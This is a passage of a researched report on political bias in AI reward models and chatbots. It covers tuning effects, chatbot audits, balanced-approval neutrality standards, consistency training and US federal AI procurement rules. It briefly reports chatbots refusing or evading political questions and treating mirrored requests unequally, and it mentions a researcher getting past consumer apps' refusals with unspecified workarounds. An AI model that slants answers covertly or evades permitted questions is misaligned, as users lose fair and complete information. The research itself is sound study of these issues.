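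These studies show that training can move a model's stance, but not how far an ordinary mixed pool moves it or how much the rule for combining votes changes the result. A direct test would recruit equal numbers of left-leaning and right-leaning raters, show them the same political answers, and train copies of one model on 60–40, 50–50 and 40–60 mixes under each rule. Every copy would need the same number of training examples, and the researchers would measure stance with many neutral prompts. Such a test need not be expensive, since Ali and colleagues paid their 1,095 raters about $6,000 in total.

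## Which way existing reward models lean, and why

A developer who balances the rater pool or adopts a new rule for counting votes doesn't start from a neutral reward model, because reward models begin as copies of language models that have already learned from a vast amount of political writing. In one test, three public reward models all scored left-leaning statements above right-leaning ones, although a different kind of test gives less clear results. How much a new counting rule could change a chatbot's stance depends partly on where any such lean comes from.

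### Scoring matched statements

One way to measure lean is to give a reward model two statements on the same topic, one from the left and one from the right, and compare the scores. *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (Fulay, Brannon and colleagues, 2024) used 13,855 such pairs, written by GPT-3.5 Turbo with instructions to keep the two statements similar in style and length. It tested three public reward models trained on ordinary preference data, and all three gave left-leaning statements a higher average score. Lean increased with model size, but the models also differed in training data and methods.

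The team then trained its own reward models without human preferences, using only pairs of true and false statements or answers. The pairs came from science questions, Wikipedia, a set of questions that tend to elicit false answers, and 4,000 simple facts and falsehoods written by language models. The researchers removed the few political examples they found. They trained three sizes of Pythia, an open family of language models, on each of the four datasets. In 11 of the 12 resulting models, left-leaning statements still scored higher on average.

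The lean varied by topic. Each number in the table is the overall effect in Fulay and colleagues' regression plus the effect for that topic. A negative number means right-leaning statements scored higher.

| Topic | Left's lead, public reward models | Left's lead, fact-trained reward models |
|---|---|---|
| Climate change | 1.37 | 0.07 |
| Labor unions | 0.67 | 0.23 |
| Minimum wage | 0.60 | 0.01 |
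| Death penalty | 0.48 | −0.15 |
| Immigration | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| Taxation | −0.13 | −0.03 |

For the public models, the right's lead on taxation is probably too small to distinguish from no lean. The left's lead on the minimum wage is 0.60, close to the 0.54 by which L leads R after training on every vote from the 60–40 pool. These reward models therefore favoured the left about as much as if they had learned from that pool. Even a lead that looks this small can have a large effect on a chatbot. If the starting model gives L and R equally often and β is 0.1, a lead of 0.60 makes the trained chatbot give L about 400 times as often as R. The comparison is rough, because the three models don't share a scale and a one-sentence statement differs from a chatbot's answer.

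Fulay and colleagues couldn't establish why training on facts makes reward models lean left. The lean is more than three times as large on labor unions as on climate change, where it should be largest if left-leaning statements scored higher because they fit the scientific evidence better. Style could also be responsible, for example if false statements and right-leaning ones both contain more negations. To check, the team trained a simple model that uses only short runs of words. It had a similar lean when trained on the machine-written facts, but on the other three datasets its lean had no clear relationship to that of the other models.

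The lean may also come from Pythia itself. Ceron and colleagues found 2.55 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one in its training text. In the test statements, GPT-3.5 Turbo may also have written slightly better arguments for the left, which would make a reward model that favours good writing look partisan.

### Matching survey answers

The second method treats a reward model as if it were answering an opinion poll. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, tested seven public reward models on 493 questions from Pew surveys. Elle had each model score every response option, then converted the scores into percentages with the same exponential formula that the Bradley–Terry model uses for two answers. The last step compares those percentages with the answers of 60 groups of Americans, using

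alignment = average over questions of 1 − W / (N − 1)

where N is the number of response options and W is the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much of one distribution has to move, and how far along the scale, to turn it into the other. An alignment of 1 is a perfect match.

Suppose survey respondents say whether the minimum wage is too low, about right or too high. Democrats split 70, 20 and 10 percent, Republicans split 20, 40 and 40 percent, and a reward model's scores imply a split of 40, 34 and 26 percent. W is 0.46 for Democrats and 0.34 for Republicans, so the model's alignment is 0.77 with Democrats and 0.83 with Republicans.

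How well a reward model matched people in general depended mostly on the model. On PRISM, for which Elle used a different distance measure, the models' alignment with all participants ranged from 0.73 to 0.93. But the models largely agreed on which groups they matched better and worse. They came closest to people from the American South with less formal education, and matched people with incomes below $30,000 relatively well. People with more extreme ideologies and members of some religious groups ranked low. The models' rankings of party groups had an average correlation of 0.83, compared with 0.42 for education groups, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The party figure is weaker evidence of agreement than it seems because there are only a few party categories to rank.

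Elle also tried telling the reward models to answer as a member of a particular group. This had little effect, and most models matched a group better without the instruction. A developer therefore can't count on simulating a jury by giving one reward model twelve different juror descriptions.

### Why the two tests can disagree

Both studies tested UltraRM and a DeBERTa reward model from the open-source project OpenAssistant, so the choice of models can't fully explain the different results. The minimum-wage survey suggests a better explanation. Its imaginary reward model scores "too low" 0.43 points above "too high", which a matched-statement test would count as a left lean. But the model still resembles Republicans more than Democrats, because its answers and the Republicans' are both spread fairly evenly over the three options. A reward model with small gaps between its scores will generally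 resemble divided groups more than groups that mostly agree, which could be why reward models match the ideological extremes so poorly.

The questions differ too. Each of Fulay and colleagues' pairs contrasts a left-leaning view with a right-leaning one, while Elle's questions also cover subjects such as science and personal relationships, where party may matter little. A group's rank in Elle's results is based on an average over all of these questions.

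When a developer trains a chatbot with a reward model, the gap between scores matters more than resemblance to a group, so matched statements are the better guide to which way the reward model would push. Scoring full answers to neutral questions would be better still, especially if they included two-sided answers like M, which a left–right pair leaves out. Both studies are also dated, since Elle collected most of the data in the third quarter of 2024. The reward models behind today's main commercial chatbots are not public.

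### What a reward model inherits

In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) traced reward models' values to the language models they were built on. They took ten leading reward models, each built on Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma, and had each one score every item in its vocabulary as an answer to 54 prompts, such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" They then looked up the scores of words that psychologists associate with agency, such as "success", and with communion, such as "love" and "friends".

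Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher and communion words lower than Gemma-based ones did. The pattern reversed when the prompt asked for the worst thing ever. One developer had trained reward models on both families with the same preference data. The Llama version gave its top scores to variations of "Freedom", while the Gemma version scored "Love" highest. The underlying language models differed in the same way, even in versions trained only to predict text.

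To test whether preference data could remove the gap, the team trained reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B with identical data and settings. With about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap narrowed early, levelled off about a third of the way through training and never closed. On another dataset, more pairs helped, and roughly 100,000 largely removed the gap. With that many pairs, reward models built on Qwen, Alibaba's model family, still differed from the Llama and Gemma ones. A gap also remained between two existing reward models trained on more than 630,000 preferences, possibly because their training method deliberately preserves more of the original language model.

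The study, which measured values rather than party, also found that the same reward models ranked moral vocabulary differently. Those based on Llama favoured words about authority and fairness, while those based on Gemma favoured words about care, loyalty and sanctity. Political psychologists associate care and fairness more with liberals, and authority, loyalty and sanctity more with conservatives, so each family favoured a mix of the two. The results show that a reward model keeps traces of the language model it came from, but those traces needn't lean left.

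Ceron and colleagues provide more direct evidence about politics. In the texts used to pretrain three open model families, they found between 1.66 and 2.55 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one. They also compared stances on eight policy issues, such as migration and social welfare, in the training data and in the models' answers. The average correlation was high, at 0.88, but it rests on few issues and can't show that changing the texts would change the models' answers.

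If reward models inherit political leanings as they do other values, a new rule for counting raters' votes will work best on issues with many votes. A reward model trained on 100 votes about the minimum wage can fit those votes whatever lean it started with. An inherited lean may remain on issues that no rater judged, or where the developer discarded the contested items.

### The shift during tuning

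Other evidence suggests that much of the lean appears later, when developers tune a base model, which has only learned to predict text, into a chatbot. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compared three models before and after this stage. It asked each version 46 questions from a large American election survey, such as whether the model would support or oppose a policy, and placed the answers on the same scale as the voters'. On the 2022 survey, strong Democrats averaged about −3.1 and strong Republicans about +4.2.

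| Model | Shift to the left, 2022 questions | Shift to the left, 2024 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 3.4 | 3.0 |
| Falcon 3 | 2.9 | 2.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.0 | 1.6 |

The base models scored close to the political centre, except for Llama, which was already at −1.7 on the 2022 questions. After tuning, all three models were close to the average strong Democrat. Qwen's shift on the 2022 questions was almost half the distance between strong Democrats and strong Republicans.

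A base model may land near the centre without holding moderate views, because it often follows instructions poorly and random answers would probably also land near the middle. Aldahoul and colleagues checked for this by reversing the order of the response options. They dropped a fourth model, Mistral Nemo, because its base version picked whichever option came first. The remaining base models gave the same answer in both orders more than 85 percent of the time, so they weren't guessing. Their answers were a near-even mix of liberal and conservative positions, while the tuned models were about as ideologically consistent as strong partisans.

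These results are compatible with those of Christian and colleagues, because language models can differ in the values they acquire from pretraining and still all move left when developers tune them. Developers often build reward models from a model that is already tuned, as Christian and colleagues did in their experiments and OpenAI did for InstructGPT, so reward models can pick up both effects.

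If tuning can move a model three points to the left, different tuning could presumably move it back. The experiments with different rater pools also suggest that preference data can shift a model's stance. But raters' votes are only one part of tuning. Ceron and colleagues found 6.3 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one in the example answers used to tune OLMo 3, compared with 4.5 in its preference data. A developer who changes how votes are counted but keeps those examples may leave much of the lean in place. Aldahoul and colleagues didn't test the tuning steps separately, so their results don't show how much each one contributed.

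### Partisan structure beneath neutral answers

Tuning can also make a model's answers more neutral. In *The Neutral Mask* (2026), Tam compared the base and tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B on 84 unfinished sentences, such as "Abortion access in America should be...". The base model's completions were often partisan, some left-wing and some right-wing. They included claims that abortion access is "a right, not a privilege" and that Medicare for All, a proposal for universal public health insurance, would be a disaster. The tuned model gave balanced or descriptive answers to every political prompt.

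Tam also used 190,491 tweets by members of Congress to find a direction in the tuned model's internal activity that separates Republican from Democratic text. A randomly chosen Republican tweet scored higher along this direction than a randomly chosen Democratic one about 94 percent of the time. On the 84 prompts, scores along this direction spanned a range of 1.75 in the base model but only 0.40 in the tuned model. Five internal features that respond to partisan talking points, such as attacks on Joe Biden, were sometimes active in the base model but never in the tuned one.

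When Tam artificially strengthened some of these features, the base model wrote partisan text but the tuned model stayed balanced. In earlier work, however, pushing the tuned model's activity along the whole partisan direction made the model reverse its stance. Tam concludes that tuning leaves the model's partisan structure intact but stops that structure from shaping ordinary answers.

That structure isn't evidence of a hidden preference. Any model that can describe what each party believes needs some way to tell the parties apart, and a developer who wants good two-sided answers would want to keep it. The tuned model's average internal score was slightly on the Republican side, but Tam attributes this mostly to the tweets used to build the measure and to the model's formal style. The base version's scores can't be read as partisan positions, because Tam derived the scale from the tuned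 version. The study also covers only one small model.

Tam's results suggest one reason why a tuned model can look neutral in one test and liberal in another. Surveys usually make a model choose between supporting and opposing a policy, with no option like M, and Tam argues that this format may cause the left lean in such tests. Aldahoul and colleagues' results offer some support, since several models took no position when asked to answer "as an LLM" and not as a voter. But the format alone can't explain why forced answers lean left so much more often than right.

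A rule under which M wins could therefore make the minimum-wage developer's chatbot balanced in its ordinary answers without changing which side it picks under pressure. Whether that matters depends on how people use the chatbot. Someone who asks for the arguments will get M, but a program that uses the same model to sort policy proposals into good and bad may consistently favor one side.

### How current chatbots score

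In June 2026, *The Washington Post* asked six chatbots political questions and sorted the answers by whether they made only left-leaning arguments, only right-leaning arguments or both. The table shows the results as reported in The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*.

| Chatbot model | Answers with only left-leaning arguments |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-5.5 | 80% |
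| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70% |
| Gab's Arya | 50% |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 | 43% |
| xAI's Grok 4.3 | 40% |
| Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7% |

Gemini presented both sides in 93 percent of its answers, and Claude did so in 57 percent. GPT-5.5 gave only one answer with exclusively right-leaning arguments. Even Arya, which the social media platform Gab markets as conservative, gave exclusively left-leaning arguments twelve times as often as exclusively right-leaning ones.

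The Decoder cautions that some right-leaning positions in the test conflict with scientific consensus, so a one-sided answer isn't always a fault. That reasoning doesn't apply to questions of value such as the death penalty, which GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek argued against although most Americans support it. Gemini's result suggests that a left-leaning default is avoidable, but it doesn't show which part of Gemini's training made the difference.

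In a newer test, Convovo, a research studio led by the Cornell professor Tapan Parikh, asked two models whom to vote for in nearly 500 races in the 2026 US midterm elections and told them to name one candidate without hedging. According to Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026), GPT-6.1 Sol chose the Democrat in 97 percent of its answers and Grok 4.7 chose the Republican in 92 percent. GPT-6.1 Sol picked the Democrat in 57 of 67 heavily Republican districts.

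Some of this may come from what the models read before answering. Grok's search results included posts from X in 41 percent of answers and a Christian conservative voter guide in 39 percent. The test also used the developer interface. The consumer apps refused to pick a candidate, according to Сизов (2026), in *Грок обирає республіканців, а OpenAI обирає демократів*, a Ukrainian report on the study, although Parikh got largely similar recommendations from them with simple workarounds. Because the *Post* used different questions and an older version of Grok, the two tests don't show that Grok moved to the right between June and October.

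Models leaned less in a Swedish study that used open-ended writing tasks. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) describes the study, which covered about 148,000 texts that six models wrote on 107 issues before the Swedish election. Most models were near the middle of Swedish politics, but Grok differed markedly on migration, crime and gender. GPT's texts were mostly neutral, whereas its answers to the *Post* were one-sided. This difference probably comes from the tasks, the model versions or the way each team classified the answers. Sweden's different political centre can't explain it, because a text that takes no side is neutral in any country.

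A single left–right score also hides differences between issues. Aldahoul and colleagues placed more than 40 models on the same scale as voters, and all of them fell on the Democratic side. Yet Mistral Large, which was liberal on healthcare, immigration and abortion, took a strongly conservative position on policing. Across all models and issues, about half the positions were to the left of the average strong Democrat, and about 3 percent were to the right of the average strong Republican. Quizzes are also limited by refusals. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* reports that when researchers gave political quizzes to seven chatbots, Gemini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 repeatedly refused to answer.

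Researchers can ask the public to judge slant instead of classifying answers themselves. For Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025), 10,007 Americans compared answers from 24 models on 30 political topics. Democrats and Republicans agreed that nearly all the models favoured Democratic views, with OpenAI's models seeming the most slanted and Google's the least. People can find an accurate answer slanted, so perceived slant doesn't show that an answer is wrong. A simple instruction to be neutral, without any new votes or retraining, significantly reduced the perceived slant, especially among Republicans, and users were more satisfied with the answers.

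## Rewarding answers that both sides accept

A developer could ask raters whether an answer represents their side fairly, instead of which of two answers they prefer. When asked which answer about the minimum wage they prefer, most people will pick the one that argues for their side, even if the developer has rebalanced the rater pool or seated a jury. But a left-leaning rater and a right-leaning one can both say that the same answer represents their side fairly without agreeing about wages.

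### Defining balanced approval

In *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, Stray (2025) proposes a standard called maximum equal approval. When a user asks about a controversial topic, as many people as possible on each side should say that the answer fairly includes their perspective, and the percentage who say so should be the same on each side. Stray compares this standard to Wikipedia's policy of writing from a neutral point of view.

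A developer could use a simpler definition of neutrality, that a chatbot never changes anyone's mind, and train for it by penalizing every shift in users' voting intentions. Stray points out that such a chatbot might hide good arguments, or even lie, whenever the truth would change someone's view. Requiring accuracy isn't enough either, because a selection of true facts can still mislead.

Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, give the standard a formal definition. Let s₁(y) and s₂(y) be the average approval that answer y gets from each side. An answer is on the Pareto frontier if no other answer would please one side more without pleasing the other less. The neutral answer is the one on the frontier with the smallest gap

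|s₁(y) − s₂(y)|

In the minimum-wage example, all three answers are on the frontier. The gap is 1 for L, 0 for M and 1 for R, so M passes. A refusal that both sides rated 0.3 would also have no gap, but it isn't on the frontier because both sides prefer M. The 60–40 split doesn't affect the result because each side's approval is an average over its own members.

Stray and colleagues tested answers against the standard but didn't train a chatbot on it. A developer could train one by predicting each side's approval of an answer and using the lower score as the reward. If the starting model gives the three answers equally often and β is 0.1, the trained chatbot would give M more than 99.9 percent of the time. Even if both sides rated M at only 0.1, the chatbot would give it 58 percent of the time, so the developer should also check that approval isn't too low.

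The standard also favors a side that scores harshly. Suppose a fourth answer leans slightly right and gets 0.7 from the left and 0.9 from the right. M wins because its scores are equal, at 0.8 each. If right-leaning raters distrusted AI and marked every answer 0.2 lower, M would get 0.8 from the left and 0.6 from the right, while the fourth answer would get 0.7 from both and win.

### What 7,434 Americans approved of

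Stray and colleagues chose 20 issues that closely divide Americans, including abortion, gun control and the minimum wage. For each issue, they took ten prompts from Reddit posts, ranging from neutral questions to angry ones. Five chatbots answered every prompt in their default style. GPT 5.4 also wrote one answer for each side and a balanced answer, which had a short paragraph for each side and a closing sentence about tradeoffs and reasonable disagreement.

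Each of the 7,434 participants stated their position on four issues, read one answer on each, and rated it on seven statements without knowing which model had written it. This produced 208,152 ratings, which the team released as the PARETO dataset. The sides are defined by people's positions on the issue rather than their parties, which matters for issues such as labor unions and the death penalty, where positions only loosely follow the liberal–conservative divide.

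The main results measure agreement with the statement "I approve of this AI response", which is broader than the one Stray proposed in 2025. A score of 0 means "strongly disagree", 0.75 means "agree" and 1 means "strongly agree". The last column counts the issues on which each kind of answer came closest to maximum equal approval.

| Answer | Conservative side | Liberal side | Issues won, out of 20 |
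|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, default | 0.64 | 0.70 | 2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, default | 0.62 | 0.69 | 3 |
| GPT 5.4, default | 0.60 | 0.72 | 3 |
| Grok 4.1, default | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0 |
| Llama Maverick, default | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0 |
| GPT 5.4, conservative case only | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0 |
| GPT 5.4, liberal case only | 0.47 | 0.75 | 0 |
| GPT 5.4, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 | 12 |

Both sides can rate the same kind of answer fairly highly. On every issue, at least one kind scored above 0.60 with both sides, and on school vouchers and hate speech the best reached 0.70. The balanced answer's average was a little below "agree", but even answers that argued only for the participant's own side averaged just 0.74 or 0.75. Equal ratings alone aren't sufficient. The two sides rated Grok's default answers almost the same, but on 19 of the 20 issues some other kind of answer pleased one side more without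 pleasing the other less.

These figures also support the minimum-wage example's assumption that people find a two-sided answer nearly as good as advocacy for their own view. On a scale where 0 is people's approval of the other side's case and 1 is their approval of their own side's case, the balanced answer scores 0.78 with both sides, close to the 0.8 assumed for M. There are large differences between issues, however. On abortion, conservatives' approval was 26 percent lower for a balanced answer than for one that took their side, while on moving police funding to social services, liberals' approval was 14 percent lower.

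The loss almost disappears when the statement is "This AI response is fair". Agreement was at most 2 percent lower for balanced answers than for answers that took the participant's side. People may see little unfairness in an answer that argues only for their side. Developers who ask about fairness need ratings from both sides, because neither side can be relied on to notice when the other's view is missing.

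GPT 5.4 wrote all the balanced answers in the study, and all in one format, so their layout may explain some of their success. Each kind of answer got about 90 ratings per side on each issue, too few to rank kinds with similar approval. Approval also fell when the user's prompt was charged, especially for default answers, so neutral survey questions would probably overstate approval in ordinary use.

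### Rewarding stated traits

Asking thousands of people about every new model is expensive, and some developers train for neutrality without counting partisan votes. Anthropic uses reinforcement learning to reward its Claude models for answers that fit written character traits. Its *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) lists several traits the company has used since early 2024. One is to answer so that "someone could neither identify me as being a conservative nor liberal". Another is to discuss different perspectives on subjects such as abortion and gun control without taking sides.

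On the minimum wage, these traits favour M regardless of the raters' politics. The company has decided what a good political answer looks like, a role Coyne calls extending the designer's judgment.

Anthropic tests the result by giving a model two requests on the same topic from opposing political perspectives, such as one to argue for a policy and one to argue against it. A grader judges whether the two answers are equally helpful, detailed and well supported. The November 2025 version had 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics. The scores for even-handedness were 97 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96 for Grok 4, 95 for Claude Opus 4.1, 94 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89 for GPT-5 and 66 for Llama 4.

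These scores don't show how much the trait rewards help. Anthropic didn't publish a comparison with a model trained without those rewards, and it gave the Claude models a system prompt (standing instructions) that also asked for even-handedness. GPT-5 and Gemini had no system prompt.

Most of the tasks also ask for help with one side's case. A chatbot that wrote equally good versions of L and R on request would score well on these tasks, even if it gave L to everyone who asked a neutral question. The test does catch a chatbot that gives a fair overview but writes a weaker essay for one side, which balanced approval could miss.

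### Rewarding equal treatment of mirrored requests

Political Consistency Training (PCT) turns a similar comparison into a reward. In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) use it against what they call covert political bias, where a model takes no open position but treats matching topics differently. In one example, GPT-5.5 wrote a long critique of Christianity but declined to write a "blanket attack" on Islam and offered a hedged critique instead.

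Their test pairs 50 left-coded subjects with right-coded ones, such as gun control with Second Amendment rights. A model has to argue that each is good, bad, right or wrong, in five different wordings. The test produces two scores:

- Sentiment Consistency measures whether the two answers in a pair use similar rhetoric. The judge looks for 38 techniques, such as adding caveats to only one side's claims.
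- Helpfulness Consistency measures how fully the model does what the user asked.

A model could do well on even rhetoric alone by hedging everything, which is unhelpful, or on helpfulness alone by agreeing with whatever the user wants, which produces slanted answers.

Phan and colleagues therefore trained Qwen3-14B, a small open model, on about 1,000 prompts of two kinds. For one kind, a judge model rewarded direct, substantive help. For the other, the judge compared each answer with a left-leaning and a right-leaning sample answer on the same topic and gave the most credit to answers midway between them. It then multiplied that credit by a helpfulness score, so an empty answer earned nothing even if it was balanced.

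| Model | Sentiment Consistency | Helpfulness Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B before training | 20.9% | 51.6% |
| Qwen3-14B after PCT | 61.5% | 95.1% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 47.4% | 87.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.5% | 72.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.0% | 76.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 39.3% | 64.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 with Anthropic's system prompt | 50.8% | 52.4% |

The small model overtook every larger one tested, and its score on Anthropic's paired prompts rose from 82 to 98 percent. The last two rows suggest that instructions alone mostly improve one quality while worsening the other, at least for Claude.

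Helpfulness Consistency, however, averages the scores of individual answers, so it doesn't measure whether a model treats both sides equally. A model that always helps the left and half-helps the right gets 75 percent, and so does a model that scores 75 percent with each side. When the system prompt lowered Claude's score, Claude may simply have become more cautious with everyone.

Choosing which subjects to mirror also requires a judgment. The list pairs systemic racism with rugged individualism and empathy with logic. These aren't opposites, and it is hard to say what treating them equally would mean. The training has a similar weakness, because the sample answers define the midpoint. Phan and colleagues acknowledge that if one sample is more extreme than the other, the model will learn a biased idea of balance.

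Treating requests equally doesn't determine the model's own stance either. When the team made the model choose between policies, its score moved from −8.1 to −5.0 on an axis where simulated versions of Joe Biden and Mitt Romney scored −9.4 and +9.5. The model became more centrist but stayed on the Democratic side.

### When models grade models

Language models, not partisans, produced the reported scores for both methods. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded Anthropic's main test, including its own answers. For PCT, Gemini 3.1 Pro supplied the rewards and the sample answers, and GPT-5.5 graded the results.

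The argument for using models as graders is that they apply a rubric more consistently than people do. Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed with GPT-5 on 92 percent of even-handedness judgments, while human graders in a similar test agreed with each other on 85 percent. Phan and colleagues used a model from a company other than Google for the final grading, so their own model couldn't succeed just by exploiting Gemini's quirks. They also report that other leading models ranked the tested models in the same order when used as judges.

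Agreement between AI graders doesn't show that they are right. Most current chatbots lean left in independent tests, and graders that share this lean could agree that a slightly left-leaning answer is neutral. People agree less often, but their disagreement may be useful, since two people from opposite sides can see different faults in the same answer.

GPT-5.5 scored 90 percent on Anthropic's paired prompts when Phan and colleagues ran them, but most of its answers in *The Washington Post*'s test gave only left-leaning arguments. Both results can be correct, because the first test measures whether the model helps each side equally and the second measures which arguments it gives when it isn't asked to take a side. A developer could use model graders for everyday training and regularly have people from both sides rate a sample of the answers. If one side's approval fell while the automated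 score rose, the developer would need to change the rubric.

### Settled facts and false balance

Approval from both sides is a poor guide when one side is wrong about a fact. If approval followed the party split in Gallup's poll on global warming, far more Democrats than Republicans would approve of an answer naming the true cause. A false answer saying that scientists are divided would earn a higher reward than the true one if half of each party approved of it.

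Stray and colleagues limited their study to questions of value partly for this reason. They also argue that few real controversies are purely factual, and that people will object to misleading arguments from the other side, which should push answers towards accuracy. That may work when the objecting readers have the better evidence, but it fails when one side rejects the correct answer, because that side can withhold the approval the answer needs. As with a jury, the developer should check the facts first and apply balanced approval only to accurate answers.

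Values can seem settled too. One participant wrote of school vouchers, "There are not two sides of this coin." Most people would reject that claim about vouchers but accept it about slavery. In *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) tested chatbots on questions based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which they thought deserved direct answers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet presented several viewpoints on 68.8 percent of the questions and avoided another 16.7 percent. A chatbot trained to balance everything could treat basic rights as one opinion among many.

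### Who counts as a side

Someone has to decide which positions an answer must satisfy. Some people want to abolish the minimum wage, some want to keep it as it is, and others want to raise it but disagree about how far. Including every position would make answers unreadable. Wikipedia's editors face the same problem when they decide which views are fringe.

Stray and colleagues suggest that if an answer has room for k positions, every like-minded group that makes up at least 1/k of the population should have a position that represents it. With room for five positions, a group needs 20 percent of the public to be sure of a place. A group with 4 percent would be sure of a place only if the answer had room for 25 positions. The rule is clear, but it depends on how many people hold a view and not on how plausible the view sounds, so it also guarantees a place to a popular falsehood.

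Critics object that treating a powerful side and a weak one alike preserves the imbalance. Stray and colleagues reply that equal approval already gives a small group more weight per person, that openly favouring one side would drive the other away, and that people often disagree about which side has the power. The last reply is the most persuasive for a general-purpose chatbot, because a developer who tried to correct for power would first have to decide which side has more of it, and the two sides dispute that.

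### Evasion and the claim that neutrality is impossible

A chatbot can avoid offending anyone by not answering. Fisher and colleagues distinguish refusal from avoidance, in which the chatbot gives related information without answering. For instance, when asked how much to spend on schools, it might state the ages of the pupils. Both responses are safe and treat the sides alike, although refusing only one side's questions is biased. But they frustrate users and can withhold information people need.

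Balanced approval rules out evasion only if people prefer real answers to evasive ones. Stray and colleagues didn't include a deliberate refusal among their eight kinds of answer. On abortion, where conservatives strongly disliked the balanced answer, a polite refusal might do surprisingly well. PCT guards against evasion more directly by giving unhelpful answers no reward.

Fisher and colleagues argue that complete neutrality is impossible. A moderate answer is also a political position, and silence tends to help whichever side is already stronger. Neutrality itself rests on values such as tolerance. Outsiders can't verify a developer's intentions or foresee all the consequences of an answer, and biased training data and raters add technical obstacles. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) cites the philosopher John Rawls, who distinguished neutrality of procedure, aim and effect and thought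 the last was impossible.

Fisher and colleagues still think developers should try to approximate neutrality, because it can be a matter of degree, as the philosopher Joseph Raz argued. They describe eight ways to do this, including presenting all reasonable views, labelling biased answers as biased, and having many chatbots with different leanings. Each has a drawback. Presenting all reasonable views can overwhelm the reader, for example, and a biased answer can still persuade people when it is labelled.

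The impossibility argument shows that no answer can be perfectly neutral, but some answers are still less partisan than others. In the PARETO study, the gap between the two sides' approval was 0.12 for GPT 5.4's default answers and 0.01 for its balanced ones. A developer can reduce that gap without finding a midpoint that everyone accepts as neutral. But the standard assumes that both sides deserve a hearing, so the developer can't satisfy someone who thinks the other side deserves none.

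### One shared answer or one for each user

A chatbot could also please both sides by giving L to left-leaning users and R to right-leaning ones. Fisher and colleagues call this reflective neutrality, as opposed to uniform neutrality, which treats everyone the same. In the PARETO data, matching answers to users' politics would raise average approval only from about 0.69 to 0.75.

ChatGPT already tailors some answers to the user. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (Algorithms+Elections Project, 2026), a preliminary audit from Princeton University, recruited 160 ChatGPT users in five states in the last days before the midterm elections. ChatGPT answered the same political questions in each user's own account, twice with memory of earlier conversations turned on and twice with it off. Two AI judges, blind to the memory setting, rated every answer from −3 (favours the Democrats) to +3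 (favours the Republicans).

Turning memory on changed the slant by about 0.1 points more than the ordinary variation between two answers. On average, answers moved 0.10 standard deviations towards the user's party. ChatGPT recommended a candidate outright in only two of 576 answers to requests for voting advice, so most of the slant came from what the answers emphasized. One went to a Michigan Democrat, whose answer scored 0 with memory off and −3 with memory on.

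The average effect is small, and the estimate relies on AI judges and a small sample. But it shows that a chatbot can give balanced answers in a test and slightly different ones to people it knows something about. Most audits use the developer interface, which has no personal history, and paired prompts and PCT both use single requests. A developer who wants every user to get M should repeat the tests with realistic histories from users on both sides.

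Fitted answers give users more control and suit someone who asks for help choosing a candidate who shares their views. For a neutral question about policy, the case for a shared answer is stronger. Stray and colleagues argue that a source both sides trust helps prevent a split into groups that no longer share basic information, and the loss in approval seems modest on most issues. They want some widely used chatbots to be neutral, but not every chatbot. A chatbot could give M by default and write L or R for anyone who asks.

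### Neutrality in federal contracts

In the United States, neutrality is also a condition of selling language models to the federal government. President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), on July 23, 2025. It requires agencies to buy only models that follow two principles. The first, truth-seeking, means answering factual questions truthfully and acknowledging uncertainty. The second, ideological neutrality, means models must be nonpartisan and developers must not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" in a model's outputs, unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them.

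The order's example of an ideological dogma is diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), which is also one of the 20 disputed issues in PARETO. A definition of neutrality that names only one side's position is unlikely to win equal approval. The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) left the example out when it restated the principle in its December 11, 2025 guidance, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (OMB, 2025).

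That guidance requires new contracts for language models to include both principles and gave agencies until March 11, 2026 to update their purchasing policies. Vendors must supply basic documents, such as a model card, and a way for users to report violations. Agencies may ask for more, including the results of bias tests, for which OMB gives the example of prompt pairs on political topics. The guidance expires after two years unless OMB extends it. The Department of Energy put the guidance into effect on May 8, 2026, in *Acquisition Letter No. AL-2026-05* (2026).

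The policy was still in force in late October 2026, although agencies were applying it differently. In an October 20 memo, the Pentagon called compliance mandatory and supplied contract templates (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*). The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of the government's purchasing, adopted a softer contract clause, effective October 19. It dropped its draft ban on embedding partisan judgments and now asks for "reasonable efforts" to make models factual and objective (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). GSA still plans a formal rulemaking, so the wording could change.

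None of these documents specifies how developers should treat divided raters. The executive order lets vendors meet its transparency requirement by disclosing system prompts, specifications or evaluations, so a published policy that M should win would seem to qualify. Its ban covers only judgments that developers encode intentionally, so it may not cover a lean that a 60–40 rater pool produced by accident. GSA's clause could still apply to such a lean, because it lets the government run its own tests for bias and "unsolicited ideological content" and suspend a model at any time.

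## Constitutions written from public input

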